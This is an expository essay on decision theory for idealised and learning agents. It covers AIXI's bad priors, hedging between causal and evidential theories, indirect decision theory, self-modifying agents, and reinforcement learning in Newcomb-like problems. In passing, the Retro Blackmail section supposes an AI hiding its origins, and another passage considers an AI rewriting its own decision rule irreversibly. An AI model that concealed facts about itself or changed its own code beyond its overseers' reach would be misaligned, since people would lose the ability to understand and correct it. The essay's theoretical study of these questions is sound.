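An agent's prior can matter as much as its decision rule. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It starts with a prior that gives some weight to every environment a computer program can describe. It then updates these weights on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, discounting future rewards. No computer could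 run AIXI, but researchers have treated it as a gold standard for AI.

A common choice is to give an environment the weight 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This length depends on the programming language. Changing the language hardly matters for an agent that only makes predictions, because it adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter prove that no similar bound holds for an agent that acts.

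The main example is the "dogmatic prior". For any policy that a computer could follow, however foolish, we can define an environment called Hell. As long as the agent follows the policy, Hell looks exactly like the mixture of environments that an ordinary AIXI expects. If the agent ever deviates, it gets zero reward forever. The dogmatic prior gives Hell and the ordinary mixture weights in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number. The two make identical predictions while the agent follows the policy, so no observation during that time can change the ratio.

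If ε is 0.01, the agent's credence in Hell is 1/1.01, or about 0.990, and stays there. Deviating from the policy is then worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, even if the ordinary environments would give the highest possible reward. So AIXI follows the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and the policy gets one bit in three right. AIXI will keep earning a third of the maximum, although it could average half by tossing a coin.

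Another example, the "indifference prior", applies when only the rewards from a fixed number of steps count. Leike and Hutter choose a programming language that scrambles the agent's actions in every possible way, with equal weight on each. The agent's actions then don't affect its expected rewards for those steps, so every policy is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents a limited, computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

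These priors look artificial, and Leike and Hutter say we should regard the programming languages behind them as unnatural. But it is hard to find a principled rule that excludes them. We could require a short program to translate between any acceptable language and a standard one, but then we have to choose the standard. With ε at 0.01, programs written in the original language need at most 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. Translating in the other direction can require a much longer program if the policy is complicated, so limiting the length in both directions would at least exclude complicated dogmas.

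The choice of prior also affects scores. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the test uses its own prior. But Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a different prior can score almost as low as any agent can. They also show that any policy a computer could follow, including doing nothing, gets almost the highest score under some prior.

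Judging policies by Pareto optimality avoids the need for a prior, but it doesn't rule out any policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Researchers knew that AIXI meets this standard, and Leike and Hutter prove that every policy does. Suppose policy B did at least as well as policy A in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently after some history. We can construct an environment that produces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that does what A does next and 0 forever to any other agent. A does better than B in that environment, which contradicts the assumption.

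This problem resembles the punishing predictor, but it can't be dismissed as unfair, because the environment responds only to what the agent does. It doesn't need to predict anything or have information about how the agent reasons. It is also simple enough to belong to much smaller classes of environments than the one AIXI considers. So, at least for policies, we don't need Skalse's boxes to show that none wins on every fair problem.

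AIXI does learn to predict the rewards of the policy it is following, though not those of actions it never tries. In a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, an agent like AIXI that looks far enough ahead comes to act optimally whatever its prior. In general, though, AIXI explores too little to correct a bad prior. One remedy is to explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current credences and acts as if it were the real one. Another agent, BayesExp, explores enough that its average shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks to zero, whatever its prior. But Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard. BayesExp sometimes has to try actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by walking into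 a trap it can't escape, since a poor reward is then the best it can still achieve.

### Three meanings of "no best theory"

"No decision theory is best" can mean that no theory wins on every problem. That is true, as the predictor who punishes X proves. Even if we allow only fair problems, Leike and Hutter's result establishes the same for policies, and Skalse's argument establishes it for theories unless we say that followers of different theories face different problems. But this conclusion is weak, because we can still have good reasons to prefer one theory to another, just as doctors have good reasons to prefer one medicine to another even though none is best for every possible patient.

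The claim that no decision theory can be best can also mean that no theory satisfies every plausible principle. Briggs's theorem and the clash over impossible outcomes both support this, but only for people who find all the principles involved plausible. A committed causal decision theorist already rejects reflective stability, and a committed evidentialist already allows an act's value as news to outweigh a unanimous vote. For them, the proofs mostly show which principles their theory gives up, while someone who hoped to keep all the principles has to abandon one.

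Finally, it can mean that no theory is best on the problems an agent will actually face, but none of these proofs shows that. If we specify how often each problem will arise and how to score the results, and there are finitely many policies, then at least one policy must have the highest average score. For example, followers of FDT average $979,000 more than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, and $1,000 less in the version of Skalse's problem built to defeat FDT. If these were the only two problems and we scored agents by their average winnings, FDT would do better than CDT as long as Skalse's problem came up less than 979 times as often as Newcomb's.

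The policy with the highest score might not match any theory that philosophers have proposed. It might also be too complicated for anyone to find, and a two-boxer could still reject the scoring method. But once the scoring method is fixed, the best policy depends largely on how common each decision problem is, which is an empirical question. An agent that doesn't know how common they are has to start from a prior and learn, and if that prior is dogmatic, the agent may never try the actions that would show it was wrong.

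## Acting without settling on one theory

An agent who has weighed the arguments for CDT and EDT may still have to choose between one box and two without being sure which theory is right. She could give some weight to every theory she takes seriously. If the agent is a machine, its designers could leave it to work out which theory is right. Either way, somebody has to pick a procedure for combining the theories or choosing between them, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of a theory.

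### Weighing credence against stakes

A doctor who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has may prescribe a drug that almost cures either one. She knows that some other drug would cure him completely, but each of the other drugs kills patients who have the wrong disease. In *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, MacAskill (2016) argues that if we should treat uncertainty about decision theory similarly, this changes the debate between CDT and EDT. On this approach, the agent gives each theory D a credence C(D) and chooses the act A with the highest Σ C(D) × V(A, D), where V(A, D) is the expected utility that D assigns to A.

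Suppose her credence is 0.8 in CDT and 0.2 in EDT, the predictor is right 99% of the time, the open box contains $1,000, and the closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. One-boxing is better by $979,000 under EDT, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 under CDT. Weighting these advantages by her credences gives 0.2 × 979,000 = 195,800 for one-boxing and 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 for two-boxing. She therefore takes one box, although she thinks CDT is four times as likely to be right.

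If the possible prize in the closed box is only $2,000, one-boxing is worth $1,980 under EDT and two-boxing is worth $1,020, a difference of $960. The weighted advantages are now 192 for one-boxing and 800 for two-boxing, so she takes both boxes. She switches to one-boxing when the prize reaches about $5,100. With the full $1 million prize, she would one-box even if her credence in EDT were just over 0.1%.

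In his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), MacAskill defends this rule with two cases that have a perfect predictor. In the first, the open box contains a stick of gum, and the closed box may contain the means to save a million children. In the second, the open box contains the means to save a million children, and the closed box may contain the means to save another million, plus a stick of gum. In each case, CDT recommends taking both boxes and EDT recommends taking only the closed box. MacAskill thinks it is clearly wrong to risk a million lives for gum, so the agent should take only the closed box in the first case and both boxes in the second. She should do the same if she faces both cases at once, although CDT and EDT both rule out that combination.

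Robert Nozick noticed that the amounts at stake affect people's intuitions about Newcomb's problem. He concluded that CDT and EDT both have some legitimate force, and that the weights he assigns them measure this force. MacAskill objects that Nozick gives no reason for the weights to take one value rather than another, whereas an agent already has credences in the two theories.

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) gives two further arguments for hedging. Suppose the open box contains $980,000 and the closed box may contain $1,000,000. With a 99% accurate predictor, both choices are worth $990,000 under EDT, while two-boxing is better by $980,000 under CDT. Even someone with a 90% credence in EDT seems to have every reason to take both boxes. But if the open box is empty, both choices are equally good under CDT, while one-boxing is better by $980,000 under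 EDT. Someone with a 90% credence in CDT should take only the closed box. Neither theory on its own requires both choices.

The other argument concerns a $5 book sent back from the year 10,000, which explains the correct decision theory so clearly that every reader accepts it. Many lives depend on the choice the agent is about to make. Buying the book and then two-boxing is $5 worse under CDT than two-boxing without it, and buying it and then one-boxing is $5 worse under EDT than one-boxing without it. Buying the book is therefore not the best option under either theory, yet it seems reckless not to buy it.

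MacAskill also uses hedging to explain why people's intuitions favour CDT in some cases and EDT in others. Most people think Susan should smoke in the smoking lesion case, as CDT recommends, and that Paul shouldn't press the button that kills all psychopaths, as EDT recommends. MacAskill estimates the stakes are about 10 times as high for EDT as for CDT in Susan's case, and more than 99 times as high in Paul's. On these figures, an agent with a 5% credence in EDT would smoke and would not press the button. But an agent with a 20% credence in EDT would refuse to smoke, since 0.2 × 10 is more than 0.8 × 1. The explanation works only for people whose credence in EDT is below about 9%.

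That may suit MacAskill, who concludes that hedging strengthens the case for CDT. If people who are nearly sure of CDT would still not press the button, the intuition that Paul shouldn't press it is weak evidence for EDT. The Wager starts from the same rule and recommends acting in line with EDT. These conclusions are compatible, because an agent can become more confident in CDT and still find that more is at stake if EDT is right.

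### The Evidentialist's Wager

In the Wager's main example, the open box contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the closed box contains ten doses or none. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing saves an expected 9.9 lives under EDT and two-boxing saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, two-boxing saves one more life than one-boxing. An agent with a credence of 0.01 in EDT and 0.99 in CDT compares 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 with 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and takes both boxes.

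Now suppose that many other people, perhaps in the distant future or on other planets, reason much as she does and face similar choices. Her choice has no effect on them, so the stakes under CDT are still one life. Under EDT, her taking one box is evidence that they will too, and she is altruistic, so she cares about the people they would save. The stakes under EDT have to rise by a factor of 11.25 before she should take one box. If the evidence raises each person's probability of taking one box by only one percentage point, 1,025 such people are enough.

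MacAskill and colleagues consider this a modest number, since by one estimate 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. They conclude that an altruist should typically act as EDT recommends, even if she is much more confident in CDT. They say the argument supports FDT over CDT in the same way, because FDT also considers non-causal links between agents. The argument doesn't apply to a selfish agent, who doesn't care what happens to strangers.

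Some agents elsewhere may have opposing goals. Suppose a woman will give her winnings to charity, with $10,000 in the open box and either $20,000 or nothing in the closed one. Her evil twin, who always chooses as she does, faces the same problem with half the money. He will spend his winnings undoing the charity's work, dollar for dollar. The stakes under CDT are still $10,000, but the stakes under EDT fall from $9,600 to $4,800. With enough evil twins, EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

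MacAskill and colleagues reply that it would be a striking coincidence if helpful and harmful agents exactly cancelled out. If harmful ones are more common, EDT's recommendation changes, but its stakes are still higher than CDT's. This reply doesn't quite meet the objection, because the stakes under EDT depend on what the decision-maker expects. Suppose she thinks helpful agents are equally likely to outnumber harmful ones by a million or to be outnumbered by a million. She is then certain that the numbers differ, but the expected effect of all these agents is zero.

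The Wager therefore works only if the agent has a reason to expect more agents of one kind than of the other. She has some evidence for this, since she herself is one person with her way of reasoning and her aims. In a large enough population, a slight imbalance is sufficient. Among 10¹⁶ people, an expected surplus of one in a trillion is 10,000 people, which is more than enough in the example. But this also makes the conclusion fragile, because a tiny change in her beliefs about the values of distant strangers could reverse what she should do with the boxes.

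An infinite universe raises another problem. If infinitely many copies of the agent face the same boxes, they save infinitely many lives whether they take one box or two, so the two acts seem equally good under EDT. MacAskill and colleagues consider a rule that compares the expected value of the two acts in ever larger regions around the agent. Under this rule, the stakes for EDT grow without limit while those for CDT stay the same, so any positive credence in EDT is enough for the Wager. But the rule conflicts with the principle that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that every view about infinite worlds faces grave problems.

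### Whether the stakes can be compared

Hedging requires putting the theories' verdicts on a common scale. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty disagree about whether this is possible, because it is hard to say how many deaths under utilitarianism are as bad as one broken promise under Kantianism. Christian Tarsney argues that precise comparisons are often possible among moral theories that share enough principles.

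CDT and EDT use the same outcomes and utilities, and differ only over which probabilities to multiply the utilities by. MacAskill and colleagues therefore require that a life or a dollar have the same value under both theories. On this scale, the Wager supports EDT almost everywhere, which might seem to favour EDT unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues respond with the evil twin case, where the same scale makes the stakes higher for CDT.

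This solution doesn't extend so easily to UDT, because UDT evaluates policies from before the agent's observations. Imagine a version of counterfactual mugging in which the predictor draws one of a million tickets. If he draws the agent's number, he asks her for $100. Otherwise, he gives her one cent if he predicts that she would have paid. Under UDT, a policy of paying is worth almost a cent. Suppose he draws her number. Refusing now saves her $100 under CDT, so if she compares that with the cent, the stakes are far higher under CDT. But before the draw, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 was an expected loss of only a hundredth of a cent, and on that scale the stakes are about 99 times as high under UDT. With equal credence in both theories, she would refuse on the first scale and pay on the second, although a dollar has the same value under both.

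An agent could avoid comparing stakes across theories by following the theory in which she has the most credence, a rule called My Favourite Theory. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson shows that in ethics this rule can lead to a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory the agent finds at all credible. He finds the same problem in several other rules that avoid comparing stakes.

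### Which rule governs the weighting

Someone who is unsure about decision theory should probably also be unsure about how to handle that uncertainty. Suppose the agent with a credence of 0.8 in CDT faces the standard Newcomb problem. If she weighs the theories by credence and stakes, she should take one box, which leads by 195,800 − 800 = 195,000. Under My Favourite Theory, she should take both, for a gain of $1,000. Now say her credence is 0.4 in the weighting rule and 0.6 in My Favourite Theory. If she weighs these two rules by credence and stakes, she takes one box, because 0.4 × 195,000 = 78,000 is more than 0.6 × 1,000 = 600. If she follows the rule she finds more credible, she takes both boxes. She now needs a third rule to choose between these two methods, and so on without end.

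MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge but assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution. They also admit that it is unclear in what sense the agent "ought" to hedge. In ethics, one can say that the true moral theory determines what is morally right, while hedging is what is rational for someone who doesn't know which theory is true. But CDT and EDT are already theories of what is rational. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether anyone ought to hedge, and argue only that people who do hedge should generally act as EDT recommends.

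The regress is less troubling for an engineer, because she only needs a procedure that works well enough and can stop wherever she likes. But the weighting rule she stops at is then another decision theory. Skalse's recipe produces a problem on which the rule loses, and the seller of $1 boxes can also exploit it. Under CDT, at least one box has an expected gain of $0.50 or more, while under EDT, buying either box loses $0.25 on average. An agent who hedges between these theories therefore buys a box whenever her credence in CDT is above one third, so she can expect to lose money even with nearly two thirds of her credence in EDT, which recommends keeping the dollar.

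### Letting an idealised process of reflection decide

*Indirect decision theory*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano on the website Arbital, proposes leaving the choice of decision theory to the AI. Christiano starts from a common idea about how to tell an AI what someone wants. People can't list all their preferences, but a person can define the utility U(w) of a world w as how good they would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI should then choose the act a with the highest value of E(U(w) ∣ do(a)). But to use this formula, someone has to specify what "do(a)" means and what probabilities to give the possible worlds, which is what the decision theories disagree about.

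Christiano's solution is to use reflection to judge acts instead of worlds. He defines U′(a) as how good he would judge the act a to be after idealised reflection, and the AI chooses the act with the highest expected U′(a). The designers don't need to choose between CDT and EDT, because they, or idealised versions of them, would settle that during the reflection. The AI can estimate the result of the reflection, taking its uncertainty into account, instead of carrying out the whole process before it acts.

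Suppose an AI facing Newcomb's problem thinks reflection has a 0.8 probability of scoring two-boxing 1,000 points higher and a 0.2 probability of scoring one-boxing 979,000 points higher. The AI does the same sum as the hedger and takes one box. But its probabilities are about what a particular process of reflection would conclude, and that process also sets the scale for the scores. The AI can also give some weight to the possibility that reflection would lead to a theory nobody has thought of yet.

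A process of reflection would have to understand the consequences of acts to score them reliably, and perhaps none could. Christiano replies that the process only has to be as wise as the AI. A process that recognised a wonderful result the AI can't foresee wouldn't help the AI to choose. He adds that we should demand much less from a process that only judges what to do today than from one we would trust with the whole future.

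With this approach, the designers must still decide in advance whose reflection counts, what information these people would have and how long they would think. They must also give the AI a prior and a method for learning what the reflection would conclude. With a prior like Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, an AI could remain convinced that reflection would condemn every act outside some foolish policy, and never do anything that would correct this belief.

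The rule "choose the act with the highest expected score" also contains some decision theory. Suppose the AI has a good record of doing what reflection would approve. The fact that it chose an act is then evidence that the act would score well. An evidential version of the rule includes this evidence when comparing acts, while Christiano's formula uses the plain expectation, which leaves it out. The two versions could recommend different acts, and the AI can't wait for the reflection's results to decide which to use.

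Christiano has a different worry, about how such an AI would work internally. He doubts that a superintelligent system would just score every possible act and take the best, because it would also have to decide what to think about and for how long. Its designers might need a single goal to organise all its parts, and maximising the value of worlds might do this better than maximising the scores of acts. He thinks this is the best reason to study decision theory now, but a weaker one than people often assume.

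### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

We may still need this planning even if an AI can rewrite its own code. An AI that notices CDT is costing it money can replace CDT with something better. Soares and Fallenstein find in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a CDT agent would stop using CDT, but that the rule it would adopt keeps some of CDT's faults.

Suppose somebody is about to copy a CDT agent and make it play the twin prisoner's dilemma against its copy. If the agent rewrites itself to cooperate before the copying, the copy will have the new code, and both will get +1. If it does nothing, both will defect and get 0. Rewriting causes the copy to cooperate, so CDT recommends it. But after the copying, the agent's code no longer affects the other player, and rewriting itself to cooperate would get the agent 1 point less than defecting, whatever the other player did. CDT now recommends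 leaving the code alone, and because the copy reasons in the same way, both defect.

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at noon is in the same position as the engineer who chose a program for a machine. It installs one-boxing code if the predictor will scan it at one o'clock, and two-boxing code if the predictor scanned it at eleven. The choice depends on when the predictor got its information. Even if the predictor won't fill the box until next year, the agent can't influence the contents at noon if the predictor uses only a scan from eleven o'clock today.

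By contrast, an agent that starts with EDT installs code that one-boxes for both the earlier and the later scan. If it has already seen inside the closed box, however, it prefers to take both boxes. A UDT agent would one-box in all three situations and has no reason to change its code for them.

| The agent can rewrite itself at noon | Starts with CDT | Starts with EDT | Starts with UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
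| Predictor will scan it at one | One box | One box | One box |
| Predictor scanned it at eleven, closed box still unseen | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Predictor scanned it at eleven, agent has seen inside | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |

These agents may have identical goals and reason equally well. Soares and Fallenstein argue that they differ because what an agent pursues depends on how it imagines the results of its options, as well as on its utilities. An agent can use its intelligence to pursue its target more effectively, but it has no reason to adopt another agent's target. So greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that all agents will arrive at the same decision theory. They will agree on many cases, such as those involving predictions that haven't been made yet, and these could be most of the problems they meet.

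Soares and Fallenstein think the remaining disagreements could be expensive, and illustrate this with a case they call Retro Blackmail. An honest AI researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million. He is cautious and will release it only if studying the code makes him confident that the AI will pay. Before he decides, the AI can rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

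If the AI would take this chance, the researcher could work that out from the original code and would leave the AI alone. But the AI follows CDT, or the rule that a CDT agent adopts when it first runs. The researcher already has his copy, and nothing the AI does now can change what that copy shows. If he is going to release the virus, the AI will lose $100 million if it can pay and $150 million if it can't. So the AI keeps its ability to pay, and the researcher, who predicts this, releases the virus. If the AI were certain that he would release it, it would even pay up to almost $50 million to stop somebody from installing the code that refuses.

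The case depends on the researcher having the original code and knowing that the AI developed from it. An AI that could hide its origins, or make others unsure of them, would be harder to exploit. It might also become powerful enough to prevent blackmail altogether. These possibilities reduce the danger, but they rely on the AI's circumstances and don't show that the AI would correct the fault in how it chooses by rewriting itself.

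### Working out the theory first

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that people should understand what a good decision is before they build a system smarter than themselves. They want the ideal procedure as a standard, so that engineers can say what their practical shortcuts approximate and why these should work in untested situations. They don't expect anyone to run the procedure itself, which would need far too much computation.

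Testing alone can mislead. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program worked with real hardware, and it produced a makeshift radio instead, which picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the circuit board would not have revealed this possibility. Soares and Fallenstein fear that a powerful AI could likewise face situations that its designers never imagined.

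They also consider an indirect approach like Christiano's, in which the AI works out which decision theory people would have wanted. They reply that this requires trusting the system to make that decision well, and they aren't sure current theory is good enough even for that. An engineer who uses CDT as a temporary measure still has to specify which part of the world counts as the AI's action. CDT treats an action as a single event that the agent sets, but a real action comes from thousands of transistors that may overheat or break.

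Nobody knows which calculation would give the right answer to the problem of logical counterfactuals, so more computing power alone wouldn't solve it. If we can't recognise a good method, we may not be able to tell whether an AI has used one. An AI could also do harm while it is still thinking. In a commitment race, for example, studying another agent for too long could give that agent a reason to commit first and leave the AI with a bad bargain.

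One reason not to settle on a theory yet is that researchers may not find an adequate one before it is needed. Soares and Fallenstein hoped in 2015 that researchers would understand decision theory well enough before anyone had to use it in practice, but in 2023 Wei Dai still listed logical counterfactuals as an open problem. Christiano's argument also supports waiting. If an AI can do the work of answering these questions at least as well as people would, choosing a theory early mainly adds the risk of committing to a mistake. Most choices also don't involve a predictor, so an AI could do much useful work while the question remains open.

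Postponing the choice of a decision theory is safest when the AI or its designers can later correct any mistakes. If an AI chooses wrongly once in Newcomb's problem, it loses some money and can still change its mind. If it rewrites its own decision rule, or makes a binding promise to another AI, it may never be able to go back. Designers who want to postpone the choice have a good reason to stop the AI from doing either until reflection on the theories has made some progress. But under this restriction, a CDT agent can't protect itself even against predictors that haven't yet seen its code.

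## What trial-and-error learners end up doing

Designers could try to avoid choosing a decision theory by training a machine to make decisions. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries various acts, receives a reward after each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned more. Nobody has to tell it which probabilities to multiply the utilities by. But what it learns in Newcomb's problem depends on how its training algorithm uses the rewards and on what the predictor knows. With the same algorithm, the machine learns to take both boxes if the predictor knows only how likely the machine is to choose each option, and to take one box if the predictor reliably foresees the act itself.

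### Learning what each act is worth

A value-based learner estimates the reward of each act, called the act's Q-value, and favours the act with the highest estimate. In every round, it picks an act, receives a reward and moves that act's Q-value towards the reward by a fraction of the gap, called the learning rate. If the Q-value is 6, the reward is 10 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new Q-value is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4. When an act also leads to a new situation, the learner adds to the reward a discounted estimate of what it can earn from there.

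The learner has to try acts with low Q-values occasionally, because some of its estimates may be wrong. An ε-greedy learner usually takes the act with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability ε it takes a different one. A softmax learner gives each act a probability proportional to e^(Q/β), where Q is the act's Q-value and β is the temperature. At a high temperature it chooses almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the act with the highest Q-value. Designers usually lower ε or β as training goes on.

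The standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes that rewards depend on the situation and the act, but not on how likely the learner was to choose that act. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse, 2021) drops this assumption. In a Newcomblike decision process, as the paper defines it, the reward and the next situation can also depend directly on the learner's policy.

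They illustrate this with self-driving cars. Suppose a company tests a car by choosing at random each day whether it will drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which it is, so they treat the car the same way on both kinds of day. Careful driving prevents accidents and adds only a little time to each journey, so it looks better. But once thousands of these cars are on the road and everyone knows they are careful, other drivers may cut them off, as some reportedly already do. Journeys then take much longer than they did in the test, and careful driving may prevent fewer accidents.

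For Newcomb's problem, Bell and colleagues use small rewards.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner takes one box** | 10 | 0 |
| **Learner takes both boxes** | 15 | 5 |

The predictor knows the learner's policy but not what the learner will do in a given round. If the learner one-boxes with probability p, the predictor predicts one-boxing with probability p, whichever act the learner takes. One-boxing therefore earns 10p on average, and two-boxing earns 15p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 10p. The policy's average earnings are p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p. These are highest when the learner one-boxes every time, which earns 10.

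A value-based learner moves in the opposite direction, because two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing for every value of p. Suppose a softmax learner starts at p = 0.5 and earns 7.5 per round. Once its Q-values reflect the gap of 5, it one-boxes with probability 0.27 at a temperature of 5, and its average reward falls to 6.34. At a temperature of 1, the probability is 0.007 and the average reward is 5.03, about half of what it could earn. Its reward falls even though it always shifts towards the act with the higher average reward.

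The learner's experiments mislead it in the same way as the car company's. If the learner nearly always one-boxes, the predictor usually still expects one-boxing when the learner occasionally takes both boxes, so those trials usually earn 15. They correctly measure what two-boxing adds when the prediction stays the same, which is the comparison CDT makes, but not what the learner would earn if it usually two-boxed.

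An EDT agent who already knew p would also take both boxes here. The predictor's guess and the agent's act are separate random draws, so once she knows p, her act gives her no further evidence about the guess. EDT favours one-boxing in this version only if she is choosing p itself. So the learner's mistake, if it is one, comes from evaluating acts rather than policies.

### What a learner can settle on

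Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if all its acts are the best ones, given that the learner is following that policy. They prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to one that is strongly ratifiable in every situation the learner meets infinitely often. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box.

The theorem requires that, in the long run, the learner almost always takes an act whose Q-value is the highest or very close to it. It also requires that, if the learner's policy converges, its Q-values converge to the true average rewards under that policy. If the learner settled on a policy that sometimes took an inferior act, its Q-values would eventually reflect that the act was worse, and it would stop taking it. Several common algorithms meet the second requirement if the process is continuous and they store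 Q-values in a table, never stop exploring and use suitable learning rates. A process is continuous if a small enough change in the policy never makes a large difference to the rewards or to what happens next.

Every continuous process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but a discontinuous process may have none. For example, if Death went to whichever city the man from Damascus was more likely to choose, and to Damascus in a tie, every policy would give the man some chance of going to the worse city. Bell and colleagues expect many real cases to be continuous. Even a predictor with the learner's source code may have to run it many times to estimate how likely the learner is to choose each action, and such estimates change gradually as the policy changes.

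A ratifiable policy can be much worse than the best one. In another of their examples, the learner chooses between acts A and B, and p is its probability of choosing A. B earns −100 × (p − 0.5)², and A earns 1 more than B. The best policy chooses A with probability 0.505 and earns about 0.5 on average. But A earns 1 more than B whatever p is, so the only ratifiable policy is always to choose A, which earns −25 + 1 = −24.

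There can also be several ratifiable policies. Suppose the learner and another player each choose A or B, and both draw their acts from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. "Always A" and "always B" are both ratifiable, and so is choosing A with probability 1/3. If the learner starts out choosing A less than a third of the time, B earns more on average and the learner moves towards "always B", which earns half as much as "always A". In any symmetric game of this kind, a policy is ratifiable exactly when neither player could gain by changing policy alone. In the twin prisoner's dilemma with separate random draws, the only such policy is to always defect.

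Learners can avoid two-boxing if they stop exploring early enough. Bell and colleagues prove that a learner whose Q-values are accurate only for acts it takes infinitely often can converge only to a weakly ratifiable policy, one whose acts all have the same average reward. Every policy that always takes the same act meets this condition, including "always one-box". A learner that happened to start by one-boxing, earned 10 every time and never tried anything else could one-box forever. It would have the best policy only because it hadn't discovered that trying both boxes would earn it 15.

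Researchers also study this problem under the name "performative reinforcement learning". *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a policy performatively stable if it is the best policy for the environment it creates, and performatively optimal if it earns the most once the environment has responded to it. In Newcomb's problem, "always two-box" is stable and "always one-box" is optimal. A common method is repeated retraining, in which engineers find the best policy for the current environment, deploy it, let the environment respond and start again. If they start with a one-boxer, the predictor expects one-boxing, and the rewards are 10 for one box and 15 for both, so retraining produces a two-boxer. The predictor then expects two-boxing, and the rewards fall to 0 for one box and 5 for both. Two-boxing still earns more, so further retraining changes nothing.

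Learners sometimes converge to a ratifiable policy that is also the best one. Bell and colleagues simulated a version of Death in Damascus in which the man earns 10 if he avoids Death, 5 if they meet in Aleppo and nothing if they meet in Damascus. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which is also the best policy and earns about 6.67 on average. Softmax learners reliably found it if their temperature fell slowly enough, in simulations that tested many cooling schedules with at least 20,000 runs each.

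### When learning never settles

Even when a ratifiable policy exists, a learner may never reach it. In the original Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner can't do this, because it always strongly favours one act.

Softmax learners can mix acts more evenly, but Bell and colleagues constructed the "Repellor Problem" to defeat them too. It has three acts in a cycle, where act 2 follows act 1, act 3 follows act 2, and act 1 follows act 3. The learner chooses them with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Each act's average reward is the probability of the act that follows it, plus a bonus. When all three probabilities are at least 1/4, the bonus is the act's own probability multiplied by 4 × 13³ × (p₁ − 1/4) × (p₂ − 1/4) × (p₃ − 1/4). Otherwise, there is no bonus.

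The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each act a third of the time, but the bonus pushes a learner away from it. Suppose the probabilities have drifted to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. The average rewards are then about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92, so the most common act earns the most and the learner chooses it even more often. Once one act's probability falls below 1/4, the bonus disappears. If the learner is choosing act 1 with probability 0.8, act 3 earns 0.8 and the others earn at most 0.2, so the learner shifts to act 3. Once it mostly chooses act 3, act 2 earns the most, and once it mostly chooses act 2, act 1 earns the most again.

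Bell and colleagues prove that a learner's policy will, with probability 1, never converge in this problem if the learner keeps exploring, uses the same learning rate for all acts, and becomes ever more sensitive to differences between Q-values, as softmax learners do when their temperature falls to zero. Bell and colleagues also plotted the direction in which a softmax learner's policy would change on average from each possible policy, and found that policies near the equal mixture move away from it.

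The Repellor Problem is artificial, but something similar seems to happen in a version of rock-paper-scissors. The learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss, and its opponent chooses moves using the same policy. If the learner always played rock, it would draw every game, which is the best possible average result. But paper would then score 1, so the learner switches to paper, later to scissors, and then back to rock. Playing each move with equal probability is ratifiable but earns an average of (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3. In five simulated runs with an ε-greedy learner, the favoured move kept changing, and each cycle took longer than the last. Simulations suggested that softmax learners don't converge either, though Bell and colleagues haven't proved this for either kind of learner.

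A learner whose policy keeps changing may still take each act a fixed share of the time in the long run. For problems with only one situation, Bell and colleagues prove that if these shares settle down and the learner nearly always takes whichever act looks best, then all acts with a positive share must earn equal rewards when each is the only act the learner takes. In Death in Damascus, for example, an ε-greedy learner might go to each city half the time overall, but at any given moment it is almost certain to choose one particular city, and Death knows which. If ε falls to zero, its average reward falls to nearly zero, while a learner that tossed a fair coin every day would average 5.

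When policies won't settle, the learner can also draw one at random from a set before each episode. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proves that an algorithm that does this approaches a limited form of stability, however abruptly the environment responds. This stability rules out improvements in the situations that the current policies tend to reach, but a very different policy might still earn more in the same environments. To rule that out too, Mandal has to assume a limit on how much the policy can affect which situations follow which acts.

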